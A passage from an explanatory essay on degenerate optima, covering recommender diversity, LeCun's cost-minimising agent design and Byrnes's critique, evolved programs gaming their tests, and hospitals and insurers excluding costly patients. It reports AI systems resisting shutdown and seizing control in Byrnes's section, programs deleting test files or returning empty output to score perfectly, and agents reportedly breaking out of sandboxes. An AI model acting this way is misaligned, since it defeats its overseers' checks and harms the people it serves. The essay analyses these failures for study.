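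Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data to tell what else a person would like. On this account, a recommender makes people more alike partly because it predicts their tastes badly, and they diverge as it improves. Netflix trains its system on signs of engagement such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. None of the changes was meant to promote less popular titles, so in this case pursuing engagement made people's viewing less alike.

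The experiment compares two versions of a mature system, so it can't show what viewing would be like without a recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes closer, using a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and hardly make viewing more diverse. Under the same model, recommending whatever is popular, or going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier, would make viewing much less diverse.

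It is hard to tell from these results whether subscribers became more predictable. With the improved recommender, the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. This could have happened because Netflix got better at predicting choices or because its subscribers became easier to predict. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving both groups the same recommender after the test and comparing how well it predicted each group's choices.

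Other experiments have looked for shifts in political opinion. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Manipulating video recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" had limited effects. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. These results are good evidence against rapid radicalisation, but weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use, which is what worries Russell.

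In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain on an experiment with X users during the 2024 US election, one expert says that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas targeting hostility has a measurable effect. The expert cautions that the experiment took place at a heated time and measured only short-term effects.

Recommenders may also promote extreme material for a simpler reason than the one Russell gives. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's main feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. If angry people click and reply, a recommender that counts clicks and replies will show them more of what makes them angry, even if it never plans ahead and their tastes never change. This is a degenerate optimum of the engagement objective, but it doesn't depend on making anyone more predictable.

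### Writers who share a chatbot

Besides choosing what people see, chatbots supply ideas and sentences that people use as their own. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from the language model GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories of writers who could get five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than those of writers working alone, and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. But the stories of writers offered one idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

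Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, although the collection as a whole became less varied. Nothing in the experiment rewarded similarity, but writers who take ideas from the same source, whether a model or a book, will sometimes get similar ones.

Sharing a tool doesn't necessarily make people's writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version further trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less diverse than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The words people contributed themselves remained as varied as before, so the loss came from the text that InstructGPT supplied. Because the people in each group shared a model, the difference between the groups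 suggests that training on human feedback was responsible.

Switching to another chatbot may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared how different models answered requests of this kind. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The comparison measures how alike the models' answers are, and people can still reject or rewrite those answers.

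Writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those with the assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also leaned towards it. The experiment shows that views shifted, not that they became more similar, but if millions of people used an assistant with the same leaning, their views could converge even though no one had trained it to make that happen.

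There is one good candidate for an objective that does reward sameness. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that raters tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, even between answers that are equally correct. The paper models the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training. The second term is minus the answer's surprise, multiplied by α, so the chatbot earns more for being unsurprising. As in the training on majority votes described earlier, a penalty with weight β discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. If all the answers are equally good, the best solution makes each one's probability proportional to

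p(y)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor about time and initially offers a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two people who ask will get the same metaphor rises from 38% to 64%, even though no one considers the river a better metaphor than the thief. For any request with many good answers, this is a degenerate optimum in the strict sense, because the reward itself is highest for the most typical one.

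As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask the chatbot for several answers and the probability of each, instead of just one. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This method doesn't change the reward or retrain the model, so someone who just asks for a metaphor about time will probably still get one that compares it to a river.

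## Cost-minimising AI and the zero-cost solution

A recommender that is rewarded for clicks has no natural stopping point, because it could always get more clicks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that machines built to minimise a cost don't have this problem, because a cost can't fall below zero. He has also proposed a design for such a machine.

### The parts of LeCun's design

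LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep a quantity called energy as low as possible on average. Energy here has nothing to do with electricity. It is a single number for how much "discomfort" the agent is in. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the agent then plans in a loop:

1. The actor, or planner, proposes a sequence of actions.
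2. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
3. The cost module gives each predicted state s an energy C(s) and adds these up.
4. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the simulation until it has a cheap plan.
5. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and is a weighted sum of separate terms:

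IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s)

For a robot, these terms might measure damage, a low battery or dangerous heat. LeCun also suggests social terms, such as one that makes people's pain unpleasant for the robot. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It trains on a memory of past states and the costs that followed them, so the agent can judge a plan without simulating it to the end. C(s) is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's estimate.

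LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent's behaviour drift. It also includes the agent's guardrails. Meta AI's summary of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the discomforts the intrinsic cost measures.

A guardrail of this kind is a penalty, even though it is called a constraint, because it is one term in a sum. Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room. Going through a crowd costs 6 units, 1 for power and 5 for breaking a rule about keeping clear of people. Going around costs 3 units for power, so the robot goes around. If a closed door raises the cost of going around to 8, the robot goes through the crowd, whereas a true constraint would still make it go around.

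A further module, the configurator, adjusts the weights u₁, u₂ and so on to suit the task. If it cut the weight on the crowd rule to a fifth, going through the crowd would cost 2 units, less than even the original way around. Fixing the terms therefore protects people only if something also limits the weights.

### What LeCun has built and said since

LeCun (2023) named the design "Objective-Driven AI" in slides for a talk at MIT. He now works on it outside Meta, where he had spent 12 years. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI, to build world models. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he said the company's V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in a video.

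That is progress on the world model, but LeCun's safety claim depends on the cost module. Meta AI's summary listed training the critic and building the configurator among the parts still to be worked out.

His description of the guardrails has become stricter since 2022, changing from a penalty to a constraint. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which he rejects Bengio's plan for a predictor with no goals and recommends "the exact opposite". He agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He thinks a system should be unable to do anything except fulfil the goals people give it, and must obey its guardrails "by construction".

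### The argument from a lower bound

LeCun put the argument about costs most bluntly in a tweet, which the forum post *Yann LeCun* reproduces. He imagines "doomers" worrying that a machine built to maximise utility will inevitably diverge, and engineers replying that they should calm down because engineers only design machines that minimise costs. "Cost functions have a lower bound at zero", he writes, so minimising them can't cause divergence "unless you're really stupid".

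To diverge here means to go towards infinity. A machine whose cost falls by 1 with every paperclip it makes can always lower its cost by making another. If its cost is instead the gap between the number of paperclips and 100, the cost reaches zero at 100 paperclips, and making more can't lower it further. LeCun is right that this removes a real danger, since much of the worry about runaway AI concerns machines whose objectives reward an unlimited amount of something.

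However, a lower bound has this effect only if the machine can reach it. Let the cost of having n paperclips be

1 / (1 + n)

This cost gets closer to zero with every extra paperclip but never reaches it. The lower bound still makes the machine easier to restrain. If each paperclip also adds an energy cost of 0.0001 units, the total cost is lowest at 99 paperclips, because each one after that adds more cost than it removes. The same energy cost would not stop the machine that scores −1 per paperclip.

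The important questions are whether the cost has a minimum and whether the agent can reach it, not whether that minimum is zero. In LeCun's design, pleasure can have negative energy, so the minimum may be below zero, and adding a constant to the cost would shift it.

### A clinic at zero cost

Even when a cost has a floor within reach, the state of the world at the floor may be terrible. Take a clinic with 100 patients. Ninety of them cost 1,000 a year each and ten cost 20,000 each, for a total of 290,000. Its planner could consider these options:

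| Plan | Patients left | Total cost | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| Treat everyone 10% more cheaply | 100 | 261,000 | 2,610 |
| Drop the ten costly patients | 90 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| Drop everyone | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A planner that minimises the total will empty the clinic. Nothing diverges, and the planner stops when it reaches zero, exactly as LeCun promises.

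An empty clinic has no average cost per patient, so it can't be the solution when the planner minimises the average. But the planner can still cut the average from 2,900 to 1,000 by dropping the ten sickest patients. To match that while keeping everyone, the clinic would have to cut the cost of treating each of those ten by 95%, to 1,000. Real hospitals and insurers face a similar incentive.

A better world model doesn't help here. It would accurately predict that closing the clinic brings spending to zero, and might predict what would happen to the patients, but the cost module would ignore that part.

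The commentary in *Yann LeCun* argues that what matters is whether the problem is convex, not whether the objective is maximised or minimised. In a convex problem, any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a worse one. But the clinic's total is already convex. Each patient dropped lowers it by a fixed amount, so an optimiser that keeps reducing the total will reach the empty clinic. Convexity doesn't prevent a bad optimum, and it makes one easier to find.

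LeCun knows from his own work that a model with zero error can be worthless. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that the difficulty in training his world models is preventing collapse, in which the model gives every input the same code and the prediction error is at its lower bound. His second example is a network that reconstructs its inputs. If its error is zero for every possible input, it has only learned to copy.

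Researchers prevent collapse by adding terms to the cost, as Maes and colleagues did with their penalty on codes that fail to spread out. LeCun would presumably handle the clinic the same way, by adding a term for untreated patients. Extra terms work for world models because researchers can state what a useful code needs and easily test whether they got it right, but people's welfare is much harder to specify.

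### Making sure of zero

Even if the cost module has a harmless zero and the agent reaches it, the agent may be uncertain that it has. Suppose a warehouse robot has to keep ten boxes on a shelf, and its cost is 1 if any are missing. It counts ten boxes, but there is a 1% chance that it miscounted, so its expected cost is 0.01. If a second, independent count cuts the chance of a mistake to 1 in 10,000, the expected cost falls to 0.0001. More counts would lower it further, but never to exactly zero.

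A small penalty for effort solves this part of the problem. If each count costs 0.001 in power, the second is worth making because it saves 0.0099, but the third isn't, because it saves less than 0.0001.

An agent whose cost is zero today can still have a reason to take control of its surroundings, so that its cost stays at zero. If there is a 1% chance each day that somebody will take a box, there is a 63% chance that at least one will go missing within 100 days. The robot could prevent this by locking everyone else out of the warehouse. This would add almost nothing to its cost unless someone had included other people's access in the calculation.

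The same reason applies to costs that can't reach zero. According to the commentary in *Yann LeCun*, there will be many of these, because some desirable outcomes involve trade-offs or limited resources. An agent that plans how to reduce such a cost in the real world will run into what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, which means that having resources, staying switched on and controlling its situation help with almost any goal.

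### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examines LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost module one by one, beginning with three likely terms: hunger, pain and curiosity. An AI that dislikes a low battery may work out that people could refuse to recharge it. It would then have a reason to persuade them not to refuse or, better still, to get into a position where it can recharge itself without asking. An AI that dislikes pain has a reason to make sure that nobody can hurt it, and a curious AI has a reason to stop people from limiting what it can explore.

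Byrnes argues against simply leaving these terms out, because an AI may not work without curiosity and because useful goals have the same effect. For example, an AI that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from having resources and not being switched off. He also doesn't think it would be enough to treat the AI well and keep its needs met. Decent treatment works with most people because they have other motives, such as friendship and respect for norms, but it doesn't reliably work with sociopaths.

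Much therefore depends on the social terms. LeCun describes these in a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether one is praising the robot and whether one is in pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

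Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and puts them on drips of morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. The AI has company, interaction, joy and praise, all at 10 out of 10, and nobody is in pain. He says that something like this seems fairly likely, though not certain, and that he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

This case repeats the clinic example, but with a cost that was meant to capture kindness. Sedated people satisfy every term in that cost, because none of the terms covers what makes the outcome horrible.

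Byrnes also expects mistakes in the two learned parts. The frozen network may be wrong about scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic may be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. Even rare mistakes matter more than they would if the agent met them only by chance, because the planner searches for the lowest predicted cost and will find plans that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. In his example, an AI that enjoys films of happy people starts to make its own, and discovers that certain odd textures make the network give absurdly good ratings.

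One reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's compressed description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the first kind of mistake less serious. But it would make the rating harder, since people would have to rate descriptions they can't easily read. Immutability is also a problem, because the world model keeps learning and changing its descriptions while the module that interprets them stays fixed. A commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning until its most abstract descriptions barely changed over five years. This would help but give up much of the benefit of a machine that learns.

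Immutability prevents drift, but it also preserves any mistake in the original terms, much as frozen labels preserved a language model's first wrong answers.

Another reader proposed training the network to predict how a typical person would feel in each situation, instead of relying on ratings. That might be more accurate, but it wouldn't obviously rule out the heroin drips, because people on heroin may well feel good. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply by someone other than LeCun, suggests changes to the architecture that might address Byrnes's objections.

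Byrnes considers the sketchiness of LeCun's cost module more serious than that of the rest of the paper. A sympathetic reader might excuse all of it, because the paper states a vision and engineers will fill in the details later. But Byrnes compares the project to bioengineering a new intelligent species, and says that work on the other parts should stop until somebody knows how to make the species care about people or stay under human control.

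### LeCun's answer

Byrnes invited LeCun to work on the problem, but LeCun doesn't seem to have answered him directly. His public statements suggest what he would say. The Decoder reports that he expects machines to have a form of morality one day, but thinks it will depend on how humans define their goals and guardrails. Byrnes would agree with that, but they disagree about how hard those goals and guardrails are to define. LeCun regards the task as ordinary engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his view that systems with built-in guardrails will be safe by construction, with a level of risk he compares to that of aircraft.

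LeCun hasn't changed his mind this year. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes that should have contained them.

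He may well be right about the sandboxes. But a degenerate optimum can be described as an agent doing exactly what it was asked, as the clinic's planner does, with results that nobody wanted. A machine that can only fulfil its stated goal would be more exposed to this than a less obedient one, because the outcome would depend entirely on how people had worded the goal.

### Programs that removed what was counted

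Much weaker optimisers than the one LeCun has in mind have already found zero-cost solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and designs by randomly changing them and keeping the versions that score best.

MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, just as a clinic without patients has no treatment costs. If each pair of neighbouring numbers in the wrong order counts as an error, the list 3, 1, 2 has one error and an empty list has none.

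In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, which left the test nothing to compare against, so every program received a perfect score. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

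These programs found the zero-cost solution through random changes and selection, without a world model or a plan. That was enough because deleting or skipping something is usually a simpler change than repairing it.

LeCun could fairly point out that, according to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all the GenProg cases by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. For the sorting program, one could also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

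Repairs like this don't always work. The computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for arrangements of carbon atoms with low physical energy. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at a single point in space. The physicists corrected their model to prevent this, but the next search found arrangements that also scored extremely well and broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. It would be hard to call them "really stupid", since they knew the subject well and had never needed their model to rule out two atoms being in the same place.

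In one of the accounts, Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software to brake planes as they landed on an aircraft carrier. The software scored better the less stress it put on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, but they applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. Feldt became suspicious because he had expected the problem to be difficult, and he found the fault in a simulation, where no one could get hurt. The kind of engineering LeCun recommends depends on having such chances to find a bad solution and correct it before it causes harm.

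The best-known example involving people is an unverified story that someone online recalled hearing from a professor who had worked at NASA. The professor's team was simulating a long spaceflight and used an evolutionary search to divide food, water and electricity among three crew members. The search scored each plan by how many days at least one of them survived. The results rose from 300 days to 350 and then 375, then jumped to around 900. The team was delighted until it saw that the plan gave two of the crew no food or water from the start and left everything to the third. When the team changed the score so that all three had to stay alive, the search settled at about 350 days again.

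The numbers are plausible, because supplies that last three people 375 days would last one person up to 1,125. But the story is second-hand, and the professor and project are unnamed, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

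## Cutting costs by excluding the people who generate them

The clinic in the previous section was invented, and the starved spaceflight crew may have been too, but consultants once counted early deaths as savings for a real country. The scores used to judge surgeons, hospitals and insurers can also improve when very ill or expensive people go elsewhere.

### Early deaths as a public saving

In 2000, the Czech arm of the tobacco company Philip Morris hired a consulting firm to find out whether smoking was a burden on public finances. According to Arthur D. Little's *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000), smoking left the state 5,815 million koruna (about $150 million) better off in 1999:

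| Effect on public finances | Million koruna |
|---|---|
| Taxes and duties | +20,270 |
| Health care, pensions and housing saved because smokers died early | +1,193 |
| Treatment of illness caused by smoking, including second-hand smoke | −12,564 |
| Days off work | −1,667 |
| Income tax lost because smokers died early | −1,367 |
| Fires | −49 |

In the study's table, smokers' early deaths saved 1,193 million koruna but cost 1,367 million in lost income tax, a net loss of 174 million. That loss is uncertain, because the consultants' estimates of the lost tax ranged from zero to 2,807 million. The surplus came from tobacco taxes. When the study became public in July 2001, CNN's *Morris study blasted* (2001) reported that the early deaths might benefit Czech finances, which the table doesn't support.

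Early deaths cost the state money here only because some smokers die while they are still earning. The consultants assumed that a third of them did. If the treasury's balance were the only goal, the best outcome would be for people to die just after they stopped work. The Czech public health leader Eva Kralikova said at the time that, by the study's logic, the best advice to the government would be "to kill all people on the day of their retirement", as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

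The study did not recommend this. It covers only public budgets and includes a warning against using it to judge whether smoking is good or bad for society. Like the clinic's total, it gives no value to the lives themselves, but no planner was using it to choose who should live. Publishing it also hurt the client, Philip Morris, because anti-smoking groups used it as evidence against the company.

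### Surgeons with published death rates

An institution is more likely to exclude people when it has a score to improve and some choice about whom to serve. In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rate of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania started its own report cards in November 1992. These scores measure deaths rather than costs, but a surgeon can improve them in the same way, by avoiding the patients most likely to die.

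Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty have a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% risk, so she can expect 2.8 deaths. If she refuses the 20 riskier patients, her death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%. But if those patients have a 20% risk of dying without the operation, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 rises to 4.8.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this pattern among elderly patients on Medicare, a US public health insurance programme. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals have little choice about whom to admit in an emergency.

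After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7 to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such difference. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year also rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients.

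The sicker patients, those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but did not change significantly under the other. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

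Refused bypasses can't explain all of this harm. Relative to the rest of the country, sicker heart attack patients in the two states were about as likely to have a bypass as before, though relative to three nearby states alone, their bypass rate fell by about one percentage point. They also received fewer angioplasties, another way to open blocked arteries, and waited longer for treatment. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them.

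Dranove and colleagues argue that other studies, which found dramatic improvements in New York's bypass results, counted only people who had the operation and so would miss harm to anyone surgeons turned away. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

### How risk adjustment works and where it fails

The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which compares each surgeon's results with what an average surgeon would achieve with the same patients:

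adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × average death rate

A statistical model uses patients' ages and medical records to estimate the expected number of deaths. If the surgeon in the example treats all 100 patients and 2.8 die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1. If she refuses the 20 riskier patients, both actual and expected deaths fall to 0.8. The ratio is still 1, so with perfect adjustment she gains nothing by refusing them.

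New York's published figures included risk-adjusted rates, but surgeons still seem to have avoided sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen.

First, doctors know things about their patients that the database doesn't record. Suppose the records show only that each of the 20 riskier patients has diabetes, and the model assigns them all a 10% risk. The surgeon can see that ten are severe cases with a 16% risk and ten are mild cases with a 4% risk. If she refuses only the severe cases, she can expect 1.2 deaths while the model predicts 1.8. Her ratio falls to 0.67, so she looks a third better than average even though her operating hasn't improved.

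Second, the gap between good and bad surgeons may be widest for very ill patients. A weak surgeon who treats only healthy people will get nearly the same results as a strong one, and will therefore be hard to identify.

The third reason is chance. With 2.8 expected deaths, one extra death raises the ratio by 36%. Even if the model is right on average, a surgeon who fears public disgrace more than she values praise has a reason to avoid patients whose outcomes are least certain.

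Risk adjustment therefore reduces the reward for excluding people but doesn't remove it. It also makes it possible to improve the score by recording more illnesses for the same patients. If the surgeon's records raised the model's predicted deaths from 2.8 to 3.5, her ratio would fall to 0.8 even though the same patients survived.

### The hospital readmissions programme

The best-studied and most disputed case is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010. Under the program, Medicare pays less to hospitals where unusually many patients return within 30 days of going home. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Penalties started in October 2012 and can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care.

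A hospital can reduce readmissions by treating people better the first time, or by refusing to readmit them when they come back. A patient who dies at home also doesn't count as a readmission. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, calculates in its *Mandated report* (2018) that the penalty for one excess heart failure readmission is almost five times the cost of the original stay. Medicare also penalises hospitals for deaths, but much less heavily.

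Readmission rates did fall between 2010 and 2016, by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. According to MedPAC, by 2016 the decline in readmissions across all conditions was saving Medicare about $1.5 billion a year.

The concern came from a 2017 study of heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. As readmissions fell, the risk-adjusted share who died within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, according to HealthExec's *Readmissions penalties don't increase mortality rates*. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) then examined 8.3 million hospital stays in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge was already rising, but the increase between successive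 periods grew from 0.27 percentage points before the programme to 0.49 after its announcement and 0.52 after penalties began. For pneumonia, the increase grew from 0.04 to 0.26 and then 0.44. Most of the extra deaths were among people whom no hospital had readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away patients who needed to return.

However, the programme was not associated with a significant increase in deaths within 45 days of *admission*. If a hospital sends dying patients home sooner, more deaths occur after discharge, but not necessarily more overall. Wadhera and colleagues leave open whether the policy was responsible.

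*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) used similar records and found no evidence of harm. In that analysis, heart failure deaths after discharge began to rise in 2007, three years before the programme, and the trend didn't change significantly when the programme was announced or when penalties began.

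For heart failure, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimate that deaths were rising by 0.004 points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 points a month afterwards. Over the 30 months until penalties began, the difference adds up to 0.18 points. This difference could easily be chance, but the study can't exclude a small harmful effect. The studies do disagree about pneumonia, because Khera and colleagues found that the rise in deaths, if anything, stopped after the announcement.

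Later evidence mostly favours the programme. MedPAC counted deaths in hospital and afterwards, and found that risk-adjusted death rates fell for all three conditions between 2010 and 2016. Hospitals that reduced readmissions most also tended to reduce deaths slightly more than others. The commission says some of the apparent improvement may come from hospitals recording more illness, but it found "no compelling evidence" that the policy had increased deaths. *ACA hospital readmission program did not increase patients' mortality risk*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later study of patients treated in emergency departments or kept under observation, who might include people whom hospitals had declined to readmit. The study found no evidence of increased deaths among these patients either.

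One exception is *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, which compared death rates with projections from earlier trends. Deaths from heart failure were 0.67 points above the projection among white patients, but not significantly above it among Black patients. Pneumonia deaths were about as projected in both groups.

Hospitals may have excluded some patients without increasing deaths overall. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compares hospitals that faced stronger and weaker penalties, and attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties. It attributes about half of that effect to better care and the rest to hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Deaths from heart attacks still fell. This makes sense if many readmissions were unnecessary, since a hospital stay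 exposes old people to infections and weakens their muscles. Unlike the clinic's planner, which gains by dropping everyone, a hospital that turned away every returning patient would soon face lawsuits and lose staff.

The programme also had to adjust for poverty, because hospitals with many low-income patients had more readmissions whatever their quality of care. Since October 2018, Medicare has set penalties by comparing hospitals with others that serve a similar share of poor patients. This makes hospitals less likely to be penalised for treating poor patients, but it may also let them avoid penalties for worse care. MedPAC cites research showing that hospitals serving the poor had worse outcomes even after researchers accounted for differences in their patients.

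### Insurers' algorithms

Insurers have a more direct financial reason to exclude people. The US government pays private companies a set amount for each person in a Medicare Advantage plan, so a company saves money on each day of care it doesn't cover. Stays in nursing facilities after people leave hospital are among the most expensive care.

UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose software nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care they will need. In November 2023, patients' families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to end coverage. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation,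 and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. If the allegation is right, the insurer reduced its own costs by shifting them to his family.

There is good evidence that denials increased. *Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to an account of its findings submitted to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025), UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that Humana denied such care in 2022 at 16 times its overall denial rate. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate subcommittee (2026) added that internal documents indicated insurers had looked for ways to deny growing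 shares of this care.

Nobody has yet shown that the software caused the increase. The timing fits, since UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) accepts the company's evidence that it doesn't use the software for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so the software can't have caused denials there. The ninefold increase in UnitedHealth's denials of skilled nursing care, also in the Senate findings, is more relevant because the company does use nH Predict for those facilities.

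The complaint is also the source of a widely repeated claim that the software has a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On these figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But on the same figures, the insurer would keep the savings from more than 99% of its denials, right or wrong, so appeals would do little to discourage wrong ones.

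Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software predicted. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If this is right, nH Predict's forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, like the grocer's forecast of bread sales. They would look accurate even if patients went home too soon, and a later version trained on those stays would predict similarly short ones.

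UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota hasn't ruled on whether it does. The court has allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead because the company promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. In March 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software's purpose, expected savings and staff incentives, but not the source code. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until December 31 to seek class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

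Humana faces a similar suit over the same software. In August 2025 a federal judge let claims including fraud and breach of contract proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). An *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gives Humana until January 13, 2027 to answer the plaintiffs' request for a class action. A third insurer, Cigna, is fighting a suit alleging that its software let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

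### A language model that keeps the refund

People still run insurance companies and can worry about lawsuits, but researchers have also tested what a language model does when it runs a business by itself. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and answers emails, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance.

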